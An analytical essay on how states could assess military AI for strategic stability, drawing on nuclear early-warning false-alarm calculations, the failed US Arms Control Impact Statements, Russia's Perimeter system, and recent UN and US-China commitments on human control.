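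A software update may change a system's effect on stability without any visible sign. Suppose reviewers approve a program that counts lorries in satellite images, and engineers later retrain it to recognise mobile missile launchers. The satellites look the same, but the rival's launchers are less safe, and the approval no longer describes what the program does. Reviewing every update would be impractical if updates arrive each week. A more workable rule would be to repeat the review when a system gains a new type of target, a new source of data or a connection to a weapon.

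### Smaller wars and the status quo

Success in preventing nuclear war could make other wars more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, one may feel safe enough to seize a town or an island. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. Schelling recalls that some Cold War analysts worried about "too much stability", which might have let the Soviet Union invade Western Europe without facing an American nuclear response. Robert Jervis thought that in principle too much stability could make the world "safe for coercion and violence", though he doubted arms control could ever create that much stability.

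The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan is often cited as evidence that nuclear weapons can make smaller wars more tempting, because Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The evidence is not conclusive, since the two countries had fought three wars before either tested one. Still, an AI system that made both sides' missile submarines harder to find could pass a nuclear stability test and yet make a war like Kargil more tempting. Officials would need to say whether they would accept that risk.

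"Stability" can also favour governments that like things as they are. A state that has occupied disputed land may call any weapon destabilising if it could help a neighbour recover the land. Similarly, a freeze on new military AI systems would tend to preserve the leading state's advantage, while a rule against seeking superiority would tend to erode it. The leading state and its rivals can each sincerely describe the rule they prefer as stabilising.

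A narrow definition reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A rule that protects second-strike forces helps only the states that have them. Ukraine has none, and the rule would count its 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases against it, even though Russia was using bombers to attack Ukrainian cities. Ukraine could reasonably object to a test based only on the drones' effect on nuclear stability.

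### An early-warning system with few false alarms

Numbers can seem to offer a way out of these disputes. Suppose an AI early-warning system detects 99.9% of nuclear attacks and gives a false alarm on only 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once in 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is:

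*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

With these figures, about 1% of alarms would be real. In a million days the system would detect one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms. Improving the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share.

Whether such a system makes war less likely depends on what its owner does when the alarm sounds. If an alarm triggers a launch, the owner has about a 31% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in any decade. If its rival has an identical system and the same policy, the chance that at least one of them starts a war by mistake in that decade rises to about 52%.

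Now suppose that officers respond to an alarm only by checking a second system, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. Both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in 274,000 years, and if both sounded, the chance of a real attack would be about 99%. Software that was disastrous as a launch trigger is now very useful. But if the second system repeats one in every 100 of the first system's false alarms, the chance that a joint alarm means a real attack falls to about 50%. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might well share that many mistakes.

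On 9 November 1979 computers at the North American air-defence headquarters displayed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. The warning system had failed badly, but the procedure around it worked: staff checked the radars and satellites directly, found no missiles and ended the alert.

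An alarm could also lead a government to disperse its bombers and send submarines to sea. That is far less dangerous than a launch, and outside a crisis the rival might only be puzzled. During a crisis, the rival might see these moves as preparation for an attack, and its own warning system might be more likely to raise an alarm.

A crisis also changes what the alarm means. The table keeps the same system and varies only the daily chance of an attack.

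| Daily chance of an attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |

If a government puts the daily chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 but the true chance is 1 in 100,000, it will conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real when the alarm is probably false. Better software can't correct this mistake, because the error is in the government's estimate of how likely its rival is to attack. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in a crisis, when both sides are moving aircraft and missiles in ways the system has rarely encountered.

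The long gap between false alarms would also encourage automation bias, since most officers would finish their careers without seeing one. An assessor therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the system is stabilising, and also needs to see the alert procedures and watch people use them.

### Proxies and bans

One way to make a stability test usable is to measure things that usually go with stability. The table lists four possible proxies and one way each could mislead.

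| Proxy | What officials could measure | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Minutes between a credible warning and the last moment to act | One side may gain minutes by taking them from the other |
| Survivability | Share of each side's retaliatory forces likely to survive a surprise attack | Officials may count only their own forces |
| Reversibility | Time needed to recall a system or switch it off | The order may not get through if an enemy jams communications |
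| Clear attribution | Time the rival needs to tell who acted, and whether it was an order or a malfunction | The rival may not believe the records it receives |

Officials would have to measure each of these proxies for both sides. A network that tracks missile submarines does no harm to its owner's forces, so it fails the survivability test only if officials also consider the rival's forces. The proxies can also conflict. An uncrewed submarine that broadcasts its identity is easy to attribute, but it is also easy to find and sink.

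Cold War analysts tried to calculate first-strike incentives from missile accuracy, silo hardness and similar quantities. Acton thinks this work had some value but concentrated on what was easy to count, leaving out emotion, bad advice and misperception. He also thinks critics were wrong to reject the whole idea of stability because the models were limited. Proxies should likewise be treated as useful but limited. A bad result is a strong reason to stop and re-examine the system, while a good result shows only that the system has avoided some known dangers.

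Bans on named uses are simpler because an official only has to ask whether a system does the forbidden thing, not what a foreign government thinks of it. Bans work best when the other side can observe a violation. The Federation of American Scientists proposed enforcing its limit on land-based missiles with several warheads by prohibiting all flight tests of them, which are hard to hide. But much of what matters in AI takes place inside software, and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that governments closely guard how they integrate AI into their forces.

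The wording of a ban also needs care. Chris McGuire complained on the same programme that people often widen a limit on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons into a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command, which would rule out the early-warning uses he favours. But the narrower ban would allow the warning system described above even if everyone treated its alarm as certain. A rule that no government may launch on a single system's alarm would address the danger more directly. The red lines Su and colleagues propose could include such a rule.

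### The Arms Control Impact Statements

The United States has tried requiring its officials to assess how new weapons would affect stability. In November 1975 Congress passed a law requiring officials to send it an Arms Control Impact Statement with each request to fund a major weapon. The law covered all nuclear weapons programmes and other military programmes costing over $250 million in total or $50 million a year. The National Security Council could add cheaper programmes on the advice of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency that advised the president.

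The idea had opponents from the start. A White House memo to President Ford (1975) reported that the Defense Department, the agency that developed nuclear warheads and the National Security Council's staff expected the statements to seriously hamper weapons development. They also feared that sensitive information would get out.

The first set of statements reached Congress in August 1976, after Congress had authorised the year's defence budget. Elmer Staats, who headed the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), describes what happened in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977). ACDA thought at least 70 programmes needed statements, but officials submitted only 16. Most were no longer than a paragraph and focused overwhelmingly on the benefits. In January 1977 officials submitted 26 more and listed 76 programmes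 that they said had no obvious effect on arms control. Congress's own researchers thought about half of those 76 needed statements too.

Much of the trouble came from asking the people who wanted the weapons to write the arguments against them. The Pentagon and the warhead agency drafted the first statements. One defence official told Staats's auditors that "Congress asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot" and that Congress was now complaining that they hadn't. ACDA could have taken over the drafting, but its staff did not want to lose the Pentagon's cooperation, which they needed for arms negotiations. Defence officials, who had once given ACDA staff information over the telephone, now sometimes let its analysts read a document but not take notes.

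A better author might not have been enough to fix the statements Congress received. Staats's auditors compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with those statements and found that the originals contained more information but not much more analysis. ACDA had drafted a checklist of questions similar to several of today's proxies, such as whether a programme would improve warning, raise the threshold for nuclear use or make deployments easier to verify. It never formally adopted the list, and the other agencies did not write one.

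The cost thresholds were also a poor guide, because they covered routine ammunition purchases and could miss cheap weapons with serious effects, such as some chemical and biological ones. The second defect would be worse for AI, since retraining a model to find missile launchers could cost far less than $50 million. Staats also criticised examining each programme "in a vacuum", because a programme's effect could depend on which other weapons a country deployed with it. For example, software that finds launchers is much more threatening when its owner has fast missiles to aim at them.

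In 1978 the U.S. Congress tried to improve the law on arms control impact statements by extending it to "technology with potential military application", which would have suited AI well. That year auditors counted 300 budget items that met the criteria and found that the latest statements covered only about half, according to GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements*. The statements still had some use, and in 1979 the Federation of American Scientists printed excerpts for what they revealed about the momentum of the arms race.

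Congress abolished the requirement in 1994. Koplow, in *Un-Repeal*, calls it a "conspicuous failure" that took up a great deal of officials' time and rarely changed a decision. He contrasts it with environmental impact statements, which began a few years earlier and spread around the world. One likely reason is that opponents of a dam can ask a court to halt it if the environmental statement is inadequate, whereas the arms control law, according to notes in the U.S. Code, barred courts from compelling anyone to comply.

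Koplow wants to revive the statements in a modified form. For military AI, the record suggests deciding which systems to assess by what they do instead of what they cost. Any system that can find a rival's nuclear forces, warn of a nuclear attack or fire without further orders would need an assessment. Someone outside the buying organisation should write it before the money is committed, with a guaranteed right to the relevant documents. Judges are unlikely to want to rule on what Russia fears, but Congress could withhold funds until it received a complete assessment.

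Secrecy would remain a problem. If an assessor wrote that a new network could find half of Russia's missile submarines, and the document leaked, an official source would have confirmed Russian planners' worst fear. Keeping the analysis classified avoids this but makes it easier for assessors to go back to writing a single reassuring paragraph. A reasonable compromise would give the full assessment to the congressional committees that control the budget and publish a list of the systems assessed, with the name of the official who signed each assessment.

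## What to do when the tests conflict

Even a complete and honest assessment may find that a system passes one test and fails another, so officials need a rule for which result should prevail. Such rules are easier to compare when applied to particular cases. One of the hardest cases is a system the Soviet Union built to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

### The Perimeter system

Perimeter is a backup system for sending launch orders to nuclear missiles when the normal chain of command is gone. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates it to 1985, based on an account by Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Many Western writers call it Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that fires by itself. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) gives a less dramatic account,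 drawn from Soviet documents, interviews and Yarynich's book.

In peacetime, Soviet missile units could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the political and military leaders would confer by telephone and could send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself launch missiles. The leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to give the order, but only after it had confirmed the explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. Perimeter's command missiles could then transmit the order directly to individual silos.

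Outsiders don't know how much choice the officers at the reserve post would have had. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis after warning the adversary. According to Podvig, documents show that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never operated that way.

Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether Dead Hand, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, had an automatic trigger. They were interviewed for a 1995 Pentagon study, which Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had stopped work on automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the military had deployed one, with sensors for light, seismic shock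 and radiation, but would activate it only in a crisis. The documents and Danilevich's account make it more likely that a launch required a human decision. RAND nevertheless describes Dead Hand as automated, and lists the possibility that it falsely detects an attack as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

Russia's "Dead Hand" system still exists. The Insider (2026), in *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, relays an investigation into a command bunker under a mountain in the Urals. According to Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military ordered for the site more than 600 kilometres of cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. But Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, points out that Russia never switched the system off, so it cannot have reactivated it. He also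 sees no sign that the building work changed how the system operates.

Perimeter can make war less likely because an attacker gains much less by killing the leadership if retaliation will come anyway. In the first-strike model, this raises *F*, the cost of striking first. Perimeter may also restrain its owner. Gizmodo presents it as a safeguard against launching unnecessarily, since leaders who know that retaliation is assured can wait out a doubtful alarm. That would explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret, since a secret system does little to deter an enemy. Perimeter has since been used as a public threat. Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la “Mano Morta”* recalls that in 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a senior Russian security official, reminded President Trump how dangerous the "legendary" Dead Hand could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new patrol areas.

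The ethical objection is that an error could kill tens of millions of people. Even without an error, the missiles would launch after deterrence had failed, when killing the enemy's population might save nobody. An officer at the reserve post could refuse to launch for that reason, but a system triggered by sensors would launch anyway. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might also have treated a single nuclear explosion as an accident and not retaliated. A machine would need a rule for that in advance.

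The dispute depends on whether an automatic system reduces the risk of a surprise attack by more than it adds through mistaken launches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If it launches by mistake once in 5,000 years on average, the total yearly risk of nuclear war falls from 0.1% to 0.03%. If it launches by mistake once in 1,000 years, the total rises to 0.11%. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision, but no test could confirm that they had succeeded. By the rule of three, 41 years without a mistaken launch supports an upper bound of only about 7% on the yearly chance of one.

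### Why it might suit Russia and not the United States

Two American strategists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to consider its own version. They argue in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that faster weapons leave a president too little time to respond, and that the country may need an automated response system based on AI. They repeated the proposal five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear expansion and Russia's threats. Supporters of automation can also argue, as *Out of the Loop Again* notes, that it would reduce the chance of missing a real attack. A reply in War on the Rocks called the idea "a recipe for disaster" and accused Lowther and McGiffin of expecting too much from future automation.

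Introducing its discussion with two former American officials, ChinaTalk claimed that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Geography partly supports this. Podvig explains that the Soviet Union had no radars near American launch sites, so its leaders could not count on the several minutes of warning that forward radars and satellites gave the Americans. Soviet officials also told the Pentagon's interviewers that geography made it hard for them to deploy submarines. The United States keeps a large part of its nuclear force at sea and has aircraft from which officers can order a launch if Washington is destroyed.

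But these facts show only that Russia needs a backup chain of command, and people can run one. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The captain can spend days finding out whether the government has survived.

An automatic system could also support aggression. Another article in War on the Rocks describes the Soviet version as fundamentally defensive, but warns that a state could use automation offensively. For example, it could seize a neighbour's province and announce that any attempt to retake it would set off a launch. A reviewer who approved the system because it protects against a first strike would then have helped the invader.

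### A reliable weapon that leaders use more often

Accuracy can make a weapon more tempting to use. Nobody has measured this effect for military AI, though in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, participants were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft on risky missions.

In a hypothetical limited war between two nuclear-armed neighbours, the defending state has a missile that hits the wrong building one time in 10. Because of that risk, its leaders approve only five strikes on bases across the border. Engineers then add AI guidance that reduces the error rate to one in 100, and the leaders approve 50 strikes. Both campaigns hit the wrong building 0.5 times on average, so the safer missile has not reduced the expected number of mistakes.

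The effect on stability depends on what provokes the enemy. If every strike has a 1% chance of starting a much larger war, whether or not it hits the right building, the overall risk rises from about 5% to about 40%. If only mistakes provoke the enemy, and each has a 10% chance of starting the larger war, the risk stays at about 5%.

Keeping the new missile out of service might not help, because commanders might use artillery instead and kill more civilians. A better response is to accept the missile but restrict its use, for instance by putting the enemy's early-warning radars off limits and requiring the head of government to approve each strike. Leaders should write these limits before a war, because during one an impressive record of successful strikes may make them reluctant to restrict the missile.

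### A fast defence with little time for checks

If a missile flying at 700 metres a second comes over the horizon 28 kilometres from a ship, the crew has 40 seconds before it hits. Carefully checking what it is could take most of that time. Many warships therefore carry a radar-guided gun, such as the American Phalanx, that can find and fire at an incoming missile without further orders.

In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. In 1991 the Phalanx on another frigate, the Jarrett, was in an automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse a missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt. Like the early Patriot, the Phalanx followed rules that engineers had written, but the crew of a gun with a learned classifier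 would face the same choice between standby and automatic mode.

The law allows the automatic mode in most such situations, because few precautions are feasible in 40 seconds. The law also gave little protection to the sailors on the Missouri, since the gun belonged to their own side.

A safety review would do better to approve particular settings for the gun than to accept or reject it outright, which would mean accepting the risk of one of the two accidents. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends "graded autonomy", slowly extending what a machine may do unsupervised, as a hospital does with a trainee doctor. It also recommends comparing the machine with the alternatives, including a human. For the gun, this could mean allowing automatic fire only when an attack is likely, and blocking it in the direction of friendly ships.

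### Telling a rival how a weapon fails

A state that shares its test results may convince a rival that an armed patrol boat is unlikely to start a war by itself, but the rival may also learn from those results how to defeat the boat.

Suppose the boat's software mistakes a warning shot for an attack one time in 1,000 in clear weather but one time in 20 in heavy rain, and that heavy rain falls 2% of the time. The average error rate is about one in 500. If the boat's owner published only the average, it would reveal little that a rival could exploit, but the rival's officers would underestimate the risk during a confrontation in a storm. Publishing the figure for rain would warn them of the danger, but they would also learn when to stage an incident that makes the owner look like the aggressor.

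*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* acknowledges that sharing information about safe shutdown and safe limits could help an adversary field better weapons. A state must weigh that risk against the danger of the adversary fielding unsafe ones. The paper suggests compromises, such as describing a weapon's general characteristics without disclosing its training data, or letting outsiders watch it operate. States can also explain how they review weapons without releasing any particular review, as the United States already does for legal reviews.

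Some safety information can be shared at almost no risk. In 1962 the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the locks the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviet Union would do something similar. Knowing that a lock exists doesn't help anyone open it. By this reasoning, the boat's owner should share its shutdown procedure and the rules for when it holds fire, keep the rain figure secret, and keep the boat in port when it rains.

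### Three decision rules

Officials could reject every unlawful option and then judge the rest by ethics, safety and stability together. They could instead require a system to pass all four tests. Or they could weigh all four together, treating lawfulness as one consideration among several. The table applies each rule to the cases.

| Case | Law as a floor | A veto for each test | Weighing all four |
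|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a human decision | Depends on the targets; if lawful, acceptable to a state that could lose its leaders suddenly | Rejected if the risk of mass death by error fails the ethical test | Accepted if it prevents more wars than it risks |
| Perimeter with an automatic trigger | Probably rejected, since nobody could call off an unlawful attack | Rejected | Could be accepted on an optimistic error rate |
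| Reliable missile | Accepted, with limits on its use | Rejected, unless the limits remove the danger | Depends on how much more often leaders use it |
| Automatic ship's gun | Accepted in some settings | Rejected in any setting that fails the safety test | Accepted when an attack is likely |
| Sharing test results | Procedures shared, exploitable weaknesses withheld | Accepted, because security is not one of the tests | Accepted, for the same reason |

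The last row exposes a gap in the rules. None of the four tests counts military value, so a mechanical application would have a state publish its boat's worst weakness. In practice, officials will always be weighing a system's usefulness too, and should say so openly. (The floor gives a more sensible answer in the table only because I have assumed that its officials do this.)

A legal floor is hard to apply to Perimeter because the law on nuclear weapons is unsettled. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that using them would generally violate humanitarian law. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake, and Perimeter exists for such a case. If all nuclear retaliation is unlawful, the floor also rules out the British letters.

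A veto has a different weakness, because doing nothing can also fail a test. A state without a backup chain of command may be tempted to launch on a doubtful alarm, but an automatic backup may kill millions by mistake. If both options fail, the veto rules out both, and the state will keep whichever it already has. Vetoes work best when there is a safe default, such as not deploying an untested drone.

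Weighing the tests against each other always produces an answer, but the answer may be unlawful. Suppose officials score two options from 0 to 10 on each of the four tests. An unlawful option that scores 0 for law and 9 on each of the other tests totals 27. A lawful option that scores 10 for law and 5 on each of the others totals 25, so the unlawful option ranks higher.

### Who would decide

These rules also give power to different people. Under a legal floor, political leaders choose only among the options the legal adviser considers lawful. Under a veto rule, the legal adviser, the test authority and the political leaders could each stop a system. Under weighing, the political leaders decide everything, and the legal adviser is one of several people advising them.

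Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it doesn't let the advisers overrule them. A legal floor therefore needs an internal rule that nobody may field a system over a negative legal opinion. The test authority should measure how often a ship's gun fires at the wrong target. It has no special claim to decide how many such errors are worth accepting to save the ship, so a minister should set that limit, with naval advice, before the trials begin. The authority should then be able to refuse any gun that exceeds that limit.

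The stability test requires a judgement about a foreign government, which elected leaders are better placed to make and answer for than engineers or lawyers. But they may also be the ones who most want the reliable missile. That is another reason to have an outsider write the assessment, and leaders who reject the outsider's advice should have to explain why. In a crisis, none of these people will have time to meet. A ship's captain will choose the gun's setting, and a few officers in a bunker may decide whether to retaliate, so the most important decision is made years earlier, when their instructions are set.

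### Do wider tests weaken the law?

Some lawyers fear that extra tests will give governments new excuses. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, warns that new terms can create parallel frameworks that undermine binding law. His clearest example is "bias mitigation", which appears in several sets of military AI principles. Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, so states that promise only to mitigate it are promising less than the law already requires. He also objects to "unintended engagements", a central phrase in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used terms such as "expanded imminence" to try to reshape the law on the use of force.

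Appeals to stability could do similar damage. A government might claim that an unlawful strike prevented a larger war. Some German jurists before the First World War argued that military necessity could override the laws of war, a doctrine that war-crimes tribunals rejected after 1945. Weighing all four tests against each other would partly revive that doctrine, because the other tests could then outweigh the law.

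This objection applies when officials weigh the law against other tests, but not when the law is a minimum that every option must meet. If officials first discard everything unlawful, further tests can only remove more options. Officials may reject a lawful tracking network because it would frighten a rival, but they may never approve an unlawful strike to reassure one. This argument is logically sound, and I think it is enough to reject the claim that wider tests must weaken the law.

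This approach assumes that the legal minimum stays fixed. Much of humanitarian law depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", and an official who wants a system for strategic reasons may interpret them in its favor. Kgomosotho is largely worried about this kind of reinterpretation. A partial safeguard is to have lawyers finish their review before they see the stability assessment, and to keep legal terms out of the other tests. A safety standard could then set a maximum rate of mistaken firings without implying that attacks by a system that meets it are lawful.

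A floor also doesn't stop governments from citing stability to oppose new law. When 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France refused to join. They said the treaty was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. They may have been right, but a state could say much the same about any AI weapon it wanted to keep. Other governments should ask that state for the same kind of evidence they would want before rejecting a weapon, showing which rival would behave differently under the proposed limit and why.

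## Which stability and safety commitments rival states have accepted

Past agreements give some idea of which limits rivals would accept. Several nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed one substantive limit on military AI, which is that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But these are political promises, and none lets one side inspect the other's software.

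### Human control over nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the analysis that reaches the president before the decision. The United States, Britain and France made a similar statement that year in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

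In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make statements similar to the American, British and French one. Xi Jinping's statement with President Biden that November came close, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the analysis that leads to it. Russia has not publicly made as explicit a statement.

In October 2026, India took a position similar to China's. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

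### Why supporters of human control voted no

In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and carry decisions about nuclear use. The UN General Assembly adopted it that December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine states that voted against it have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

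The Americans, British and French therefore voted against something close to their own policy, though the two texts differ in scope. The three governments had promised human control over actions "critical to" a nuclear decision, and each can decide for itself which actions are critical. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems themselves. These include equipment that routes messages automatically, which under a strict reading could also need a human supervisor.

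The Assembly also made its demand "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that the nuclear powers prefer to discuss on their own terms. Britain and France neither voted against nor abstained on a broader resolution about military AI adopted the same day, which suggests they objected more to the Assembly setting rules for nuclear forces than to the UN discussing AI.

American and Russian officials have given broader reasons for resisting UN texts. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.) When the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Russian delegate said it would undermine the existing expert talks in Geneva, according to the UN's *First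 Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Neither statement was about Mexico's text, but both governments could have applied the same reasoning to it.

*First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, treats the nuclear-armed states' votes as a sign of "grave danger". The votes are weak evidence that anyone plans to let software launch missiles, since several of these states have promised not to. They more strongly suggest that nuclear powers will not let other governments define human control for them, but rivals would need a shared definition to apply a stability test to each other.

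### What human control would require

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), human authority over launches will be meaningful only if cooperative agreements turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The principle alone is too loose. A warning officer, a general and a president could all approve a launch after seeing only one program's summary of the radar data, which would keep three humans in the loop but leave the only real judgement to the program.

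A first safeguard would therefore be a second, independent warning system. The president would also need to know when the two systems disagree. A single confidence score averaged across both would not show this.

Time to decide is just as important. If AI cuts the analysis of a warning from eight minutes to three, the president could have five more minutes to think. But military planners might use those minutes to set an earlier launch deadline. Human control would then require a minimum decision time or, better, an end to prompt retaliation, as Daryl Kimball wants.

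The system should also do nothing if the human does nothing. A president who had four minutes to stop an automatic launch would have some control, but could lose it because of a bad telephone line. In December 2024 Congress included a version of this safeguard in a statement of policy, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement also covers validating messages from commanders. An entirely human missile crew could still obey a forged order, so no program should be able to produce a valid launch code.

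A government could adopt all of this on its own, but its rival could not see most of it and would have to decide how far to trust a description.

### The UN talks on military AI

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, in December 2024. The committee vote had been 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and six states abstaining. According to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, states named arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and encouraged each other to consider humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. That comes close to naming all four tests, but the resolution sets no standard that a system could fail.

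Its successor passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes this resolution and the one on nuclear command as pioneering efforts to understand the consequences of military AI.

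The practical result was a decision to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, where states could discuss the secretary-general's report, existing proposals for norms and possible next steps. Such meetings can help governments learn what others mean by "human control" or "escalation", but they fall far short of negotiating a limit.

The talks on autonomous weapons are further along. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 163 states voted for a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

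The convention's members then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, which ended on 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

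About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* explains that all 128 parties must agree, so any one government can block a rule. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Some observers and former military officials now suggest starting a separate process without the consensus rule. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded this way in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty.

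A binding treaty on autonomous weapons could add a safety test to the law. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. A reviewer applying such a rule would have to assess how predictable a weapon is, which current legal reviews do only in part. The treaty would do less for stability, because it would probably not cover systems that don't select targets for attack, such as a network that tracks a rival's missile submarines.

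### The channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

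The announcements did not define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The channel would be used much more under Triolo's threshold, which would have covered several of the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents. Chan's might have covered none of them.

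Triolo also pointed out that a government cannot report incidents it doesn't know about. Both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then to employ technical staff who could assess the reports. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that any incident affecting nuclear command should be reported quickly to both leaders.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange would be a safety measure of the kind Danzig recommended in 2018, although Bessent was talking about advanced models in general and did not mention weapons.

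Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that neither government included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two countries should keep AI under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

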